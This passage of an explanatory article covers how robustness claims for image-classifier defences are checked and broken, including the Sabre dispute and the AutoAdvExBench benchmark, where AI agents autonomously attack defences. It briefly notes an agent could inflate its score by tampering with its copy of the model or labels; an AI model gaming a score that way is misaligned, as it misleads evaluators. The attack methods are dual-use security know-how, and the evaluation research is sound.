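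Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. This makes the claims implausible, but it is weaker evidence than a result that violates the grey-image bound, because such classifiers might exist even if nobody can make them run fast enough to use.

### Automated checks

With access to the code, researchers can automate some of this work. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) propose six signs of a failing attack in *Indicators of Attack Failure*:

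- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's output changes erratically when the image changes slightly.
- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model classifies correctly.
- The attack is still improving when it stops.
- Its images fool the substitute model used to compute gradients but not the real defence.
- It fails even with no limit on the changes.

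Each sign suggests a fix. For instance, if an attack finds an adversarial example but loses it in a later step, the evaluator can change the code to keep the best image found so far.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test an attack by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack can find it. They keep the defended network's internal layers but replace its last layer with one that has two possible answers. They train this layer to give one answer for sampled images close to the original and the other for an image near the edge of the perturbation budget. An adversarial example then certainly exists, so an attack that often misses it is too weak.

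For 11 of the 13 defences examined, the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to check the original attack on "ensemble everything everywhere".

GPT-4 wrote all of the code for Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian, following his instructions, though he thought writing it himself would have been faster. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark later tested whether language models could break defences on their own. Carlini and colleagues found that their best combination of AI agents broke 87% of the defences presented as homework-like exercises, but only 37% of those in real research code. At these rates, an agent's failure to break a real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Newer models may well do better than the ones they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.

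### What the path of an attack shows

PGD produces a new image at every step, and evaluators usually report only the final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path to see whether it could reveal how robust a model is. He trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three random starts:

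| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then followed PGD from a single start on 3,000 images that each model had classified correctly. The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained models, and the final values differed by only 0.052. He concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, because these two models' accuracies differ by almost 60 points at a budget of 0.2. But he measured the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar.

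His result on gradient directions is more useful because it shows that steady gradients are not a measure of robustness. He compared the gradients at successive steps of the attack on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the start of the attack, the average was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2, even though the second model was slightly more robust at the budget he used.

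Durgule found that the step at which a model first misclassified an image separated the three models most clearly. This is partly because the measure includes the share of images the model classifies correctly at every step, which is the accuracy under attack on the images he selected. None of his models was a defence known to mask its gradients, so the study doesn't show whether an attack's path can reveal that the attack is failing. The loss curves levelled off before step 20, but a curve can also level off because the attack is stuck.

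### Failing and passing

An evaluation that fails one of the mathematical checks is wrong, but the defence may still have some robustness. A paper could report an impossible accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.5 and a correct figure of 80% at 0.1. The researchers need to fix the attack and repeat every measurement, because the fault may have affected the results at all budgets.

Passing every check doesn't establish robustness, because a weak attack can produce consistent results. For example, 40 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network more than FGSM did, as it should, but using more steps and more random starts reduced it by almost four more percentage points. Similarly, an attack that finds a planted adversarial example may still miss others.

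Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not, although it was one of the strongest defences known at the time.

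## How is a claimed break verified?

To show that a defence is weaker than claimed, an attacker has to produce altered images that the defence misclassifies. Other people can then check those images without trusting the attacker or understanding the attack. An impossible figure in a results table shows that an evaluation failed, but it doesn't provide an adversarial example.

### What others need for the check

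The attacker has to provide:

- the exact version of the defence, including its code, settings and trained weights
- the original images with their true labels, and the altered images in the same order
- the largest change to any pixel in each altered image, and its lowest and highest pixel values
- the accuracy of the unmodified defence on the original images and on the altered ones

The last two items are measurements that anyone can repeat with the first two. File size is no obstacle, since 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 images take up about 3 megabytes uncompressed. A sceptical reader could check the claim in five steps:

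1. Confirm that the weights are the ones the authors released. Comparing hashes is enough (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does).
2. Classify the original images. The accuracy should match the published clean accuracy, apart from sampling error.
3. Subtract each original from its altered version, and check that no pixel has changed by more than the budget or left the range from 0 to 1.
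4. Replace any altered image that fails step 3 with its original.
5. Classify the resulting set with the unmodified defence.

The accuracy in step 5 is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images, however the attacker found the altered versions. Step 4 also shows how much a few invalid images affect the result. Suppose a paper claims 70% robust accuracy, an attacker reports 30% on 1,000 images, and 50 of the altered images are over budget. Even if the defence classifies all 50 originals correctly, its accuracy rises to at most 35%, so the claim of 70% is still wrong.

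The attacker also has to report results, including failures, for the whole test set or a random sample of it. You can't check an accuracy figure with 100 successes picked from 10,000 test images.

Step 1 matters because changing the model is a different kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guidelines that attacks that flip bits in a network's weights or cause errors in its data processing are outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

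Step 3 must measure changes the same way the defence's claim does. The guidelines give the example of a defence that claims to resist changes with a Euclidean size of up to 1.5. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the usual max-norm limit, but the Euclidean size of that change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is over 1.5.

### Searching on a copy, scoring on the original

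Whether an altered image fools a model depends only on the image and the model, not on how the attacker found the image. The attacker can use a simplified copy of the model, a different network or guesswork. Attacks on defences with unusable gradients are therefore legitimate even though they use a substitute for the defended model to find the image.

Some of these attacks stay close to the original defence throughout. BPDA, for example, classifies the image with the real component and uses a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. Other attacks remove the component that makes the attack difficult for the whole search and return to the full defence at the end, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.

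The images should be scored on the full defence, not on the copy. Suppose an attacker removes the purifier from the copy and fools the remaining classifier on 95 of 100 images. With the purifier back in place, 70 of those 95 stop working and the five that failed on the copy still fail, so the attack succeeds on 25 images. The attacker should run all 100 through the full defence, because an image that fails on the copy can sometimes fool the original.

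A model the attacker trained is also a copy. Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian worked on all 100 models he had trained himself, but Zhu and colleagues could have replied that he had trained them badly. It was therefore important that he also tested the attack on the models they had released.

### How a claimed break can be wrong

Attackers often have to retrain or re-implement a defence because its authors released no weights or the code no longer runs. Carlini and colleagues tried to run 211 defences for AutoAdvExBench and gave up on most after a few hours each, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong.

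A copy of a defence can run without matching the original's performance. In the benchmark's results from March 2025, the copy of Shan and colleagues' honeypot defence classifies only 37.7% of unattacked images correctly. Either the copy is faulty or its detector rejects far too many clean images, and in both cases an attack on it would be weak evidence about the original. An attacker who retrains a defence should therefore first reproduce its published clean accuracy, then run the original paper's attack and check that the robust accuracy is close to the published figure.

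A claimed break also has to specify which version of the defence was attacked. In the same results, accuracy under the best attack was 3.1% for one version of the Sabre defence and 99.2% for another, although both classified over 99% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks may not have worked with the second version's code, so that version isn't necessarily more robust.

Evaluation mistakes can make a model look broken without any attack. Many networks need pixel values on a particular scale and misclassify ordinary pictures if the evaluator skips the conversion. Some networks also behave differently during training, when they may switch off random parts or let the other images in a batch affect each prediction. If the evaluator forgets to turn this behaviour off, accuracy can fall. If the labels are in the wrong order, accuracy on ten equally common classes drops to about 10%. All these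 faults also lower accuracy on the original images if the evaluator uses the same code for the original and attacked images.

Subtracting the original images from the final ones shows whether an attack exceeded its budget. Networks that take values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 are a common source of confusion. Every change is numerically twice as large on that scale, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255 in the network's units. An attacker who makes this conversion twice allows changes of 16/255 on the original scale. The faulty first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded its budget for a different reason, but the subtraction would have exposed that mistake too.

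Saving an image can also change the result. Attacks produce fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file rounds each value to a whole number of steps from 0 to 255. If an attack depends on changes smaller than half a step, rounding removes them. Rounding can also push an image over the limit on changes. The MNIST limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 steps, so a pixel changed by the full amount may be rounded to 77 steps, or 0.302. This can't happen with a limit of exactly 8 steps if the original values are whole numbers. JPEG files are worse because compression alters the pixels again. The safest procedure is to save the images in a lossless format and load them back before measuring the changes and scoring the defence.

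Papers on CIFAR-10 write the perturbation budget as either 0.031 or 8/255, which is closer to 0.0314. A strict check at 0.031 would reject every image that changes any pixel by the full 8/255.

Measuring pixels cannot show that an altered image still belongs to its original class. According to the 2019 guidelines, the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that it does. Fort questioned this assumption for some of the attacks on his defence. An evaluator can test it by asking people to label altered images without telling them the original class. The same people should also label unaltered images, because people misread some small, blurry photographs anyway.

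A claimed break of a randomised defence needs to be retested with new random numbers. Suppose each altered image fools the defence on 10% of random draws. If the attack tries each image up to 50 times and stops at the first success, its reported success rate will be 99.5%. When someone else classifies the saved images once with new random numbers, only about 10% will fool the defence.

An attack that computes the wrong gradient can still find images that fool the defence, and those images are valid. A bug that weakens the search for adversarial examples therefore makes the attack look less effective but doesn't make the claimed break false, whereas the same bug in a defence paper would exaggerate the defence's robustness. Bugs in the code that enforces the budget or calculates the score are more dangerous because they can make a failed attack look successful, which is a good reason to do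 the final check with separate code.

### From an announcement to a replication

People who claim to have broken a defence publish very different amounts of evidence. The table lists the forms of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it lets others check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement with an accuracy figure | Almost nothing | Any of the errors above |
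| A paper describing the attack | Whether the method and threat model make sense | The code, or the model it ran on |
| The attack's code | Whether a second run gives the same result | Errors in the code, which a second run repeats |
| The altered images and the exact model | The budget, the pixel range and the accuracy | The true classes of the images |
| Confirmation by the defence's authors | Whether the attacker used the right model and settings | The accuracy, if they looked at only a few images |
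| A separate attack by a third party | Whether the weakness shows up with different code | The model, if both teams used the same faulty copy |

The last two rows are hard to rank because the authors know their defence best and have good reason to object to a mistaken attack, while a third party has less at stake. Adversarial images are quicker to check than attack code, but only the code lets people attack other images or an amended defence. Both become useless if nobody can run the defence any more.

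Attackers have little incentive to prepare all this for a single defence. Carlini and colleagues write that academics don't usually regard one break as a research contribution, so published papers tend to break eight to thirteen defences at once and look for common causes. Someone who breaks only one may just publish a short note.

### Telling the defence's authors

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all 13 defences they had attacked and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. The researchers behind 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also released the code for every attack. They could examine the original code of all 13 defences because it was either public or supplied on request.

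Twelve acknowledgements out of 13 are strong evidence that the attacks were real, since the authors could easily have pointed out a wrong setting or a missing component. They are weaker evidence about how much robustness remains, because authors can accept that an attack works without accepting the exact accuracy reported or agreeing that their idea has no value. Tramèr and colleagues themselves write that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness. The missing reply isn't evidence either way about the thirteenth attack, which readers can judge from the code.

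Tramèr and colleagues use the term "responsible disclosure" for showing an attack to the defence's developers before publishing it. The term comes from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals exploit it. Few people depend on a newly published research defence, so a delay usually protects nobody. The main benefit is that the developers may notice a mistake in the attack before it is published.

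### Breaks by AI agents

AutoAdvExBench automates much of this checking. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started with about 612,000 preprints, used a simple text classifier and then GPT-4o to narrow them to 1,652, and chose 211 defences by hand. They succeeded in running the defences from 46 papers. Some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version, so the benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code. It also has 24 from a self-study course on evaluating robustness, which presents known defences in the simplest possible code.

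For each defence, an AI agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) receives the source code, a function that classifies images correctly with the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent may also receive the defence's paper, but this didn't help in early experiments. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget, and may use any method and any amount of computation.

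The score is the defence's accuracy on the images the agent returns, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning or read its code, which would be slow with many agents and 75 defences. If the evaluator keeps a separate copy of the model and the labels, an agent can't improve its score by tampering with its own copy. A successful attack doesn't by itself refute a defence's published figure.

In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini and colleagues give these success rates:

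| Attacker | Teaching code | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two individual models did almost equally well on the teaching code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as the other model, so tests on the teaching code alone would not have shown most of the difference.

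In the March 2025 preprint, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages. Of the 51 real defence implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to classify images in a standard format, made 22 differentiable, found a useful direction with FGSM on 13, and extended the attack to PGD on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first stage, before it had a model it could try to differentiate.

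The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. In other cases, the agents understood the attack poorly. One agent handled an awkward component by making up a gradient equal to the sum of the input pixels, which doesn't help find an adversarial example. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agents never found the right way around this.

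Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so a model could have learned them in training. That would make the agents look more skilful than they were, but it wouldn't make their altered images less valid. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much at the time, because giving an agent the published attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. Newer models may make better use of such papers.

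The benchmark's website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, provides logs of attacks by agents up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The logs help explain why an attack worked or failed, but the altered images are still the evidence for a break.

Claude Opus 4, the newer of the two individual models in the conference figures, came out in May 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, quotes still older figures, the preprint's 75% and 13% for the best agent. It attributes the gap to the complexity and changing versions of real code, and suggests giving agents access to software documentation, which might have helped with the TensorFlow defences.

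The closest newer result is about attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 existing attacks by repeatedly modifying and testing them. The agents started with a library of attacks and a scoring script, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle the old, poorly documented code of many image defences.

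## What happened when the Sabre defence was attacked?

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a purification defence that filters each input and then rebuilds it before classification. The paper appeared in May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. By the start of July, Nicholas Carlini had published four attacks on the defence. Its code changed repeatedly during the dispute.

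### The method and the claims

Sabre first applies adaptive spectral filtering to each input, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail and is meant to remove adversarial noise. A neural network then reconstructs the input from what remains, and a classifier labels the result. Diallo and Patras designed Sabre to handle several kinds of data and withstand white-box attackers.

A filter much simpler than Sabre's, one that replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, can undo some changes but not others. If both pixels start at a brightness of 0.53 and an attacker lowers one to 0.50 and raises the other to 0.56, the filter returns both to 0.53, which undoes the attack. But if the attacker raises both to 0.56, their average is also 0.56, and the change gets through. Any filter that keeps enough of an image to classify it, including Sabre's, must let some changes through. Evaluators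 have to test whether those changes can fool the classifier.

Diallo and Patras claimed that on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, Sabre cut the best attack's success rate from 29% to 11%. If the 11% counts only images that the model first classified correctly, and clean accuracy was about 90%, robust accuracy would be about 80%. That is higher than the 73.71% of the 2024 model on RobustBench.

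Carlini (2024) argues in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the published results already showed signs of gradient masking. On MNIST, the accuracy claimed at a budget of 0.5 was far above what is possible when an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. In another result, accuracy was 83% on clean inputs and 94% under attack. If both figures come from the same inputs, the attack corrected at least 11 of every 17 mistakes the model made on clean inputs.

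### Four attacks in outline

| Code attacked | What Carlini changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original public release | Removed a BPDA wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| First revision, with a rounding step | Put a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST with black-and-white pixels; 100% on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained |
| Second revision, using the authors' model | Skipped another rounding step during the search | 0% accuracy |
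| Later revision | Reversed the direction of the attack's steps | 4% accuracy |

A low figure is bad for the defence in every row except the second, where a high figure is bad because it is the attack's success rate.

### The unnecessary wrapper

The original evaluation code wrapped Sabre's preprocessing in BPDA, which substitutes an approximation for a missing or useless gradient. Sabre's preprocessing already had a usable gradient, so the approximation only weakened the attack.

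The two-pixel filter shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 3 units for each unit of brightness added to the first filtered pixel, and falls by 1 unit for each unit added to the second. The usual form of BPDA treats the filter as if it did nothing, so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. These changes cancel when the filter averages them, so the loss stays the same.

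The real gradient takes the averaging into account. Each original pixel contributes half of its brightness to both filtered pixels, so its effect on the loss is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit. The attacker should therefore brighten both. If each rises by 0.03, both filtered pixels also rise by 0.03, and the loss increases by

3 × 0.03 − 1 × 0.03 = 0.06.

An attack that follows the approximate gradient can use up the change it is allowed to make to the input on changes that the filter removes. The model then looks robust even though a different change of the same size would fool it.

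Carlini deleted the wrapper and reran the attack from the original repository, which reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%. He describes this attack as too simple to be interesting. Deleting the wrapper didn't weaken the defence, because the wrapper affects only the gradient.

This attack is strong evidence against the version that Diallo and Patras had released. Carlini used their code and changed one line, so he couldn't have broken the defence by re-implementing it badly. The mistake is easy to make. Other researchers had used BPDA to break many defences, so an evaluation that uses it can look careful. An evaluator can guard against the mistake by running the attack with and without the wrapper.

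### A new rounding step

Diallo and Patras replied that their first release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. Carlini accepted that public code can contain bugs, especially after people have tidied it up for release. But he objected that the new version, besides correcting mistakes, also rounded pixel values, a step the paper had not described.

The number of decimal places depended on the perturbation budget ε:

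d = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25 ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 ),

where ⌊…⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The formula looks elaborate, but it has only two possible results. For budgets below 0.08, the code keeps one decimal place. For larger budgets, it keeps none, and every pixel becomes either 0 or 1.

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the defence therefore turns each digit into pure black and white. This binarisation gives real protection, because a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 still rounds to 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5. In a handwritten digit, these are mostly the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.

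Rounding helps much less on colour photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the formula rounds to one decimal place, so the boundaries lie at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. If brightness values are evenly spread, about 63% of them are close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push them across. Rounding can also magnify the attacker's change. A value of 0.54 rounds to 0.5, but if the attacker raises it by 0.02, it rounds to 0.6, so the classifier receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget. Coarser rounding would prevent some of this, but rounding to 0 or 1 would leave a colour photograph with only eight colours.

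Rounding is also a case where an attacker needs BPDA, because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sabre's code uses a function called "diff_round", apparently a smooth approximation of rounding. A close approximation is almost flat between its jumps, so its gradient is usually close to zero too. The revised evaluation had no BPDA wrapper around this function, so Carlini added one, again by changing a single line.

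On binarised MNIST, this attack succeeded 21% of the time. This is a much weaker result than the first, and the attack did not remove the model's robustness. Carlini compares it with a reported 13% success rate against binarisation alone. Sabre's other components therefore seem to have added no robustness to this very simple preprocessing, and may have made it slightly worse. The two figures could come from different networks or attacks, so the eight-point difference is less informative than the lack of any visible improvement.

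The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, but Carlini had trained the model himself, so Diallo and Patras could reasonably ask whether he had set it up as they intended. They replied that their fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

### Was the rounding part of the defence?

Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras said they left the additional details out of their paper because the details were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. He answered that if the rounding was unnecessary, the defence described in the paper was the one he had reduced to 0%, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

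His argument is convincing. Readers can usually fill in the routine details a paper leaves out, such as how the code loads an image, but they could hardly have guessed this rounding rule. On MNIST, the rule seems to account for most of the robustness that survived the second attack. Lack of space is also a weak excuse, since Diallo and Patras's paper takes up 19 pages of the conference proceedings and the rule fits on one line.

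If the first release was incomplete, as they said, the published accuracies may have come from code that included the rounding. That would explain why the released version failed so badly. But the paper would then have described a different defence from the one whose results it reported, and a reader who followed the description would have built the version that fell to 0%.

### Going public

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras his second attack about six weeks before he published anything. He says he emailed them six times during that period to ask for the adjustment they had mentioned. They gave him no code or description of it, and didn't tell him where to find it in the paper. He then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but that produced nothing new either.

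He published his paper and a blog post on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. In the post, he says several people he respects had tried to talk him out of it. He also says he felt bad about criticising volunteer reviewers, but thought anyone who knew the basic checks would have rejected the Sabre paper.

Six weeks is a short time to repair a defence and test it properly. But Diallo and Patras had told him they already had a way to prevent the attack, and describing it should have taken much less time than developing it. The conference was also close, and if he had waited longer, people would have heard the original claims without knowing about the attacks.

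### The third version

At the end of May, Diallo and Patras sent Carlini new code that they said would stop his attack. The update changed about 300 lines, and he says the paper described none of the changes. He broke this version by disabling another rounding step, a single line of code, while his attack searched for adversarial examples, and accuracy fell to 0%.

This time, he attacked the authors' own model, so they could no longer object that he had trained it badly. An attack can legitimately skip a component while searching for adversarial images, as long as the complete defence classifies the final images. Skipping is more likely to succeed when rounding changes the image only slightly and the attack has pushed the classifier well past the point where it changes its answer.

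After the second attack, one could still have believed that Sabre worked on CIFAR-10 with the right adjustment, which Carlini had not yet seen. Sabre's authors then supplied the code they said was right, and the third attack broke it too.

### The fourth attack and the missing confirmation

The final version of Carlini's paper, dated 1 July 2024, includes a fourth attack, made after another change to the code. It reduced accuracy to 4% by reversing the attack's steps so that each moved against the gradient. If the computed gradient were correct, these steps would make the classifier more likely to give the right answer, so the attack can work only if that gradient tends to point the wrong way. In that case, the ordinary attack would help the classifier, and the measured accuracy would be high. An evaluator could catch this by comparing the attack with random noise, which would probably lower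 accuracy more. Trying both directions would also catch it, but would take twice the computation.

Carlini says that Diallo and Patras would not check his last set of altered inputs, so they haven't confirmed the 4% result. The earlier attacks make it easy to believe but don't prove it. Each revision was a new defence, and Carlini could have used the wrong settings for this one or exceeded the budget by mistake. The first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" had such a fault, which the defence's developer found when he reproduced the attack. Diallo and Patras were the people most likely to notice any mistake in Carlini's fourth attack. Their refusal leaves readers with only his measurement, and it isn't evidence that he was right.

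### The other replies

Diallo and Patras also answered Carlini's criticism of their original evaluation. They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre removes noise from its inputs. This could be part of the explanation. If the reconstruction network has learned from noisy images, it may handle them better than clean ones.

Carlini replied that an attack that left every input unchanged would then have been stronger than theirs. Even if their explanation is right, the attack still made changes that helped the model, so the 94% is very weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who chooses harmful ones.

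Diallo and Patras also replied that they had left adaptive attacks to future work. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues were already calling such attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defences. Diallo and Patras had also described their attacker as having full knowledge of the model, and such an attacker would adapt to the filter. The first attack needed no new strategy, since it was the attack from their own repository with a faulty gradient corrected. Postponing adaptive attacks therefore doesn't excuse Sabre's failure against it.

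They also said that attacks without gradients were outside the paper's scope. A paper can't test every attack, and some of these need many queries. But leaving them out of the evaluation doesn't stop an attacker from using them, and someone who knows the whole model can still try random changes. The reply also doesn't affect the four breaks, which all used gradients.

The last objection was to Carlini's use of GPT-4. Carlini's paper gives Sabre's MNIST accuracy at a budget of 0.5 as 92.66%, which GPT-4 estimated from an image of the Sabre paper. Diallo and Patras replied that a language model should not judge papers. Carlini's blog post gives the accuracy as "over 60%", which doesn't strictly contradict the 92.66% figure, though few people would describe it that way.

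Diallo and Patras have a point about the estimate, because a figure with two decimal places looks like a measurement, and a language model's reading of a graph isn't one. A machine-written review on a web page about their conference talk shows another risk, since it praises Sabre as a "well-engineered defense" and doesn't mention the attacks. But the criticism of the 0.5 result doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement, because both 60% and 92.66% are far above the grey-image limit.

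### After the attacks

Readers know Diallo and Patras's replies mainly from quotations in Carlini's paper. These are better evidence than paraphrases, but Carlini chose which passages to include. A longer statement from the two researchers might explain why they changed the code each time, or why they declined to check the last inputs.

Patras's *Publications* page still listed the Sabre paper in December 2025, without a correction. This means little by itself, because academics' publication lists rarely mention disputes. The website of their research group, the Mobile Intelligence Lab, had no statement about the attacks in August 2026.

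No outside team appears to have published a full replication of Carlini's results. The closest evidence comes from AutoAdvExBench, where AI agents reduced one version of Sabre to 3.1% accuracy but failed against another. The success gives his findings some support, although he also helped build the benchmark. The figures can't confirm any one of his four results unless someone matches each benchmark version to the code he attacked.

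Carlini wrote that hundreds or even thousands of people could break defences like this one, and that he was surprised so few tried. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defence accepted at one of four leading security conferences, provided they sent him the attack before he published his own.

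## What do attackers and defence authors disagree about?

Arguments about broken defences often mix up whether an attack works with what counts as part of the defence. For example, anyone with Carlini's altered images and the right weights could have checked whether Sabre misclassified them. But they couldn't have settled by running code whether the defence included a rounding rule that the paper never mentioned.

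Suppose an attacker reports that a defence has 12% accuracy under attack, and the authors reply that the real figure is 65%. The two sides may be using different weights, images or budgets, and a rerun that both watch will settle the matter. But if the authors accept the 12% and object that the attack relied on knowledge no attacker would have, a rerun can't resolve that, because the disagreement is about what the paper claimed, or should have claimed.

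### Attacks invented after publication

Suppose a paper reports 70% accuracy under PGD, and two years later someone reduces it to 20% with a new attack. The authors can correctly say that their measurement was accurate and that they ran the attacks that existed at the time. The later attacker also had the advantage of a finished defence to study and no deadline.

Attackers argue that a defence should withstand attacks designed for it, because someone who wants to fool a deployed model can design one. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed every existing attack, including its usual settings, against earlier defences, so there is a good chance that it will work badly on a new one. Defence authors should therefore assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as it takes. Carlini (2020, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*) adds that authors may restrict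 the threat model but may not choose the attack.

A new attack that lowers the defence's accuracy to 20% refutes some wordings of the paper's claim but not others. "70% under PGD with 100 steps" describes an experiment and remains true. "70% robust accuracy at 8/255" covers every change within that limit, including changes nobody yet knew how to find, so the new attack refutes it. Authors who make the broad claim in their abstract can't respond to the attack by saying they meant only the narrow one.

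Whether defence authors deserve criticism for a broken defence depends on whether they could have found the attack themselves. Carlini accepts that people eventually break most security defences, but says this usually takes an interesting new attack. Defences against adversarial examples often fail against old ones. After he and his co-authors attacked 13 of them, Carlini wrote that they had failed in basically the same way as the defences of two years earlier, by making gradient descent difficult, even though their authors had argued at length that this wasn't happening. He says this was true in every case, which seems too sweeping, because one of the 13 was fully differentiable and its authors had attacked the wrong component.

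A test with a cut-off date could show whether a defence's authors should have found the attack. An outside team would receive the finished defence and use only techniques published before the authors submitted their paper. If the team broke the defence, the authors could have done so too. Part of this work might be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) observes that adaptive attacks consist of reusable building blocks, and proposes a computer search through combinations of them to find attacks on unfamiliar defences. If such a search breaks a defence, its authors can hardly say the attack was unforeseeable. Someone may still break a defence that survives the search by using a new kind of building block.

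### What the attacker may know

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights private, so outsiders can only send inputs and see the outputs. Testing the classifier against an attacker who knows everything about it can therefore seem needlessly harsh.

Attackers and defence authors disagree about what a defence may keep secret. The usual standard is Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and allows only small secrets, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system.

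Having a very large number of possible secrets doesn't satisfy the second condition. AI-Guardian hid its trigger behind a secret mask, which selects from 784 pixel positions. If any selection is allowed, there are about 10 to the power of 236 possible masks, far more than the 3.4 × 10 to the power of 38 keys of a 128-bit cipher. Carlini still found the mask with 785 images, because he could use white pixels to learn about each position separately. With a good cipher, a guess that gets most of the key right looks no better than any other wrong guess. It is also doubtful that AI-Guardian satisfies the first condition, because the network learns the trigger during training, so replacing the trigger would take at least some retraining.

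Fresh randomness is easier to defend than a fixed secret. An attacker can accumulate information about a fixed secret over many queries, but learning the random numbers drawn for one input doesn't help with the next.

There is also a logical reason to test against white-box attackers. They can ignore the weights and do whatever a black-box attacker would do, so

true accuracy against white-box attackers ≤ true accuracy against black-box attackers.

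A defence that really keeps 60% accuracy against attackers who know everything about it keeps at least 60% against attackers who know less. But a model that keeps 90% accuracy against black-box attackers may have no robustness once its weights leak.

Defence authors may still make a narrower claim, which a white-box attack can't refute. Athalye and colleagues left one defence out of their 2018 study because its authors claimed only black-box security. Carlini would like conferences to accept more papers with restricted threat models.

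Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists is much harder to justify. Carlini and David Wagner once used such attackers, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. Carlini and colleagues write that the two now regret not saying so explicitly, and discourage citing the work to justify such weak tests.

Authors who rely on a secret could settle the dispute by publishing everything else. Outsiders would then query the running system as often as the threat model allows and submit their altered images. The authors would also have to replace the secret and report what that required.

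### When a defence changes

Zhang and colleagues found a bug in their first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere", fixed it and tried again. It seems unfair to let attackers correct their mistakes but reject a defence the first time its code fails. Research code often contains errors, and a small repair may not change the idea behind a defence. Defence authors also have some support for leaving details out of a paper. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to specify everything within a typical eight-page limit, and they suggest treating the source code as the definitive reference.

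But if the code defines the defence, changing the code can change the defence, so a corrected defence is a new one. Correcting an attack doesn't raise this problem, because the attack still tests the original claim. Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to release the model that produced their published figures, so that others can compare their own results with the paper's.

If authors keep changing a defence until a particular attack fails, that failure is little evidence that other attacks would fail too, because the authors have selected a version that this attack can't break. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that once a model has been adversarially trained against the strongest available attack, that attack is probably no longer the strongest against it.

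Each version therefore needs a new adaptive attack, which takes time. Getting a defence to run can take longer than attacking it. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as evaluating their security.

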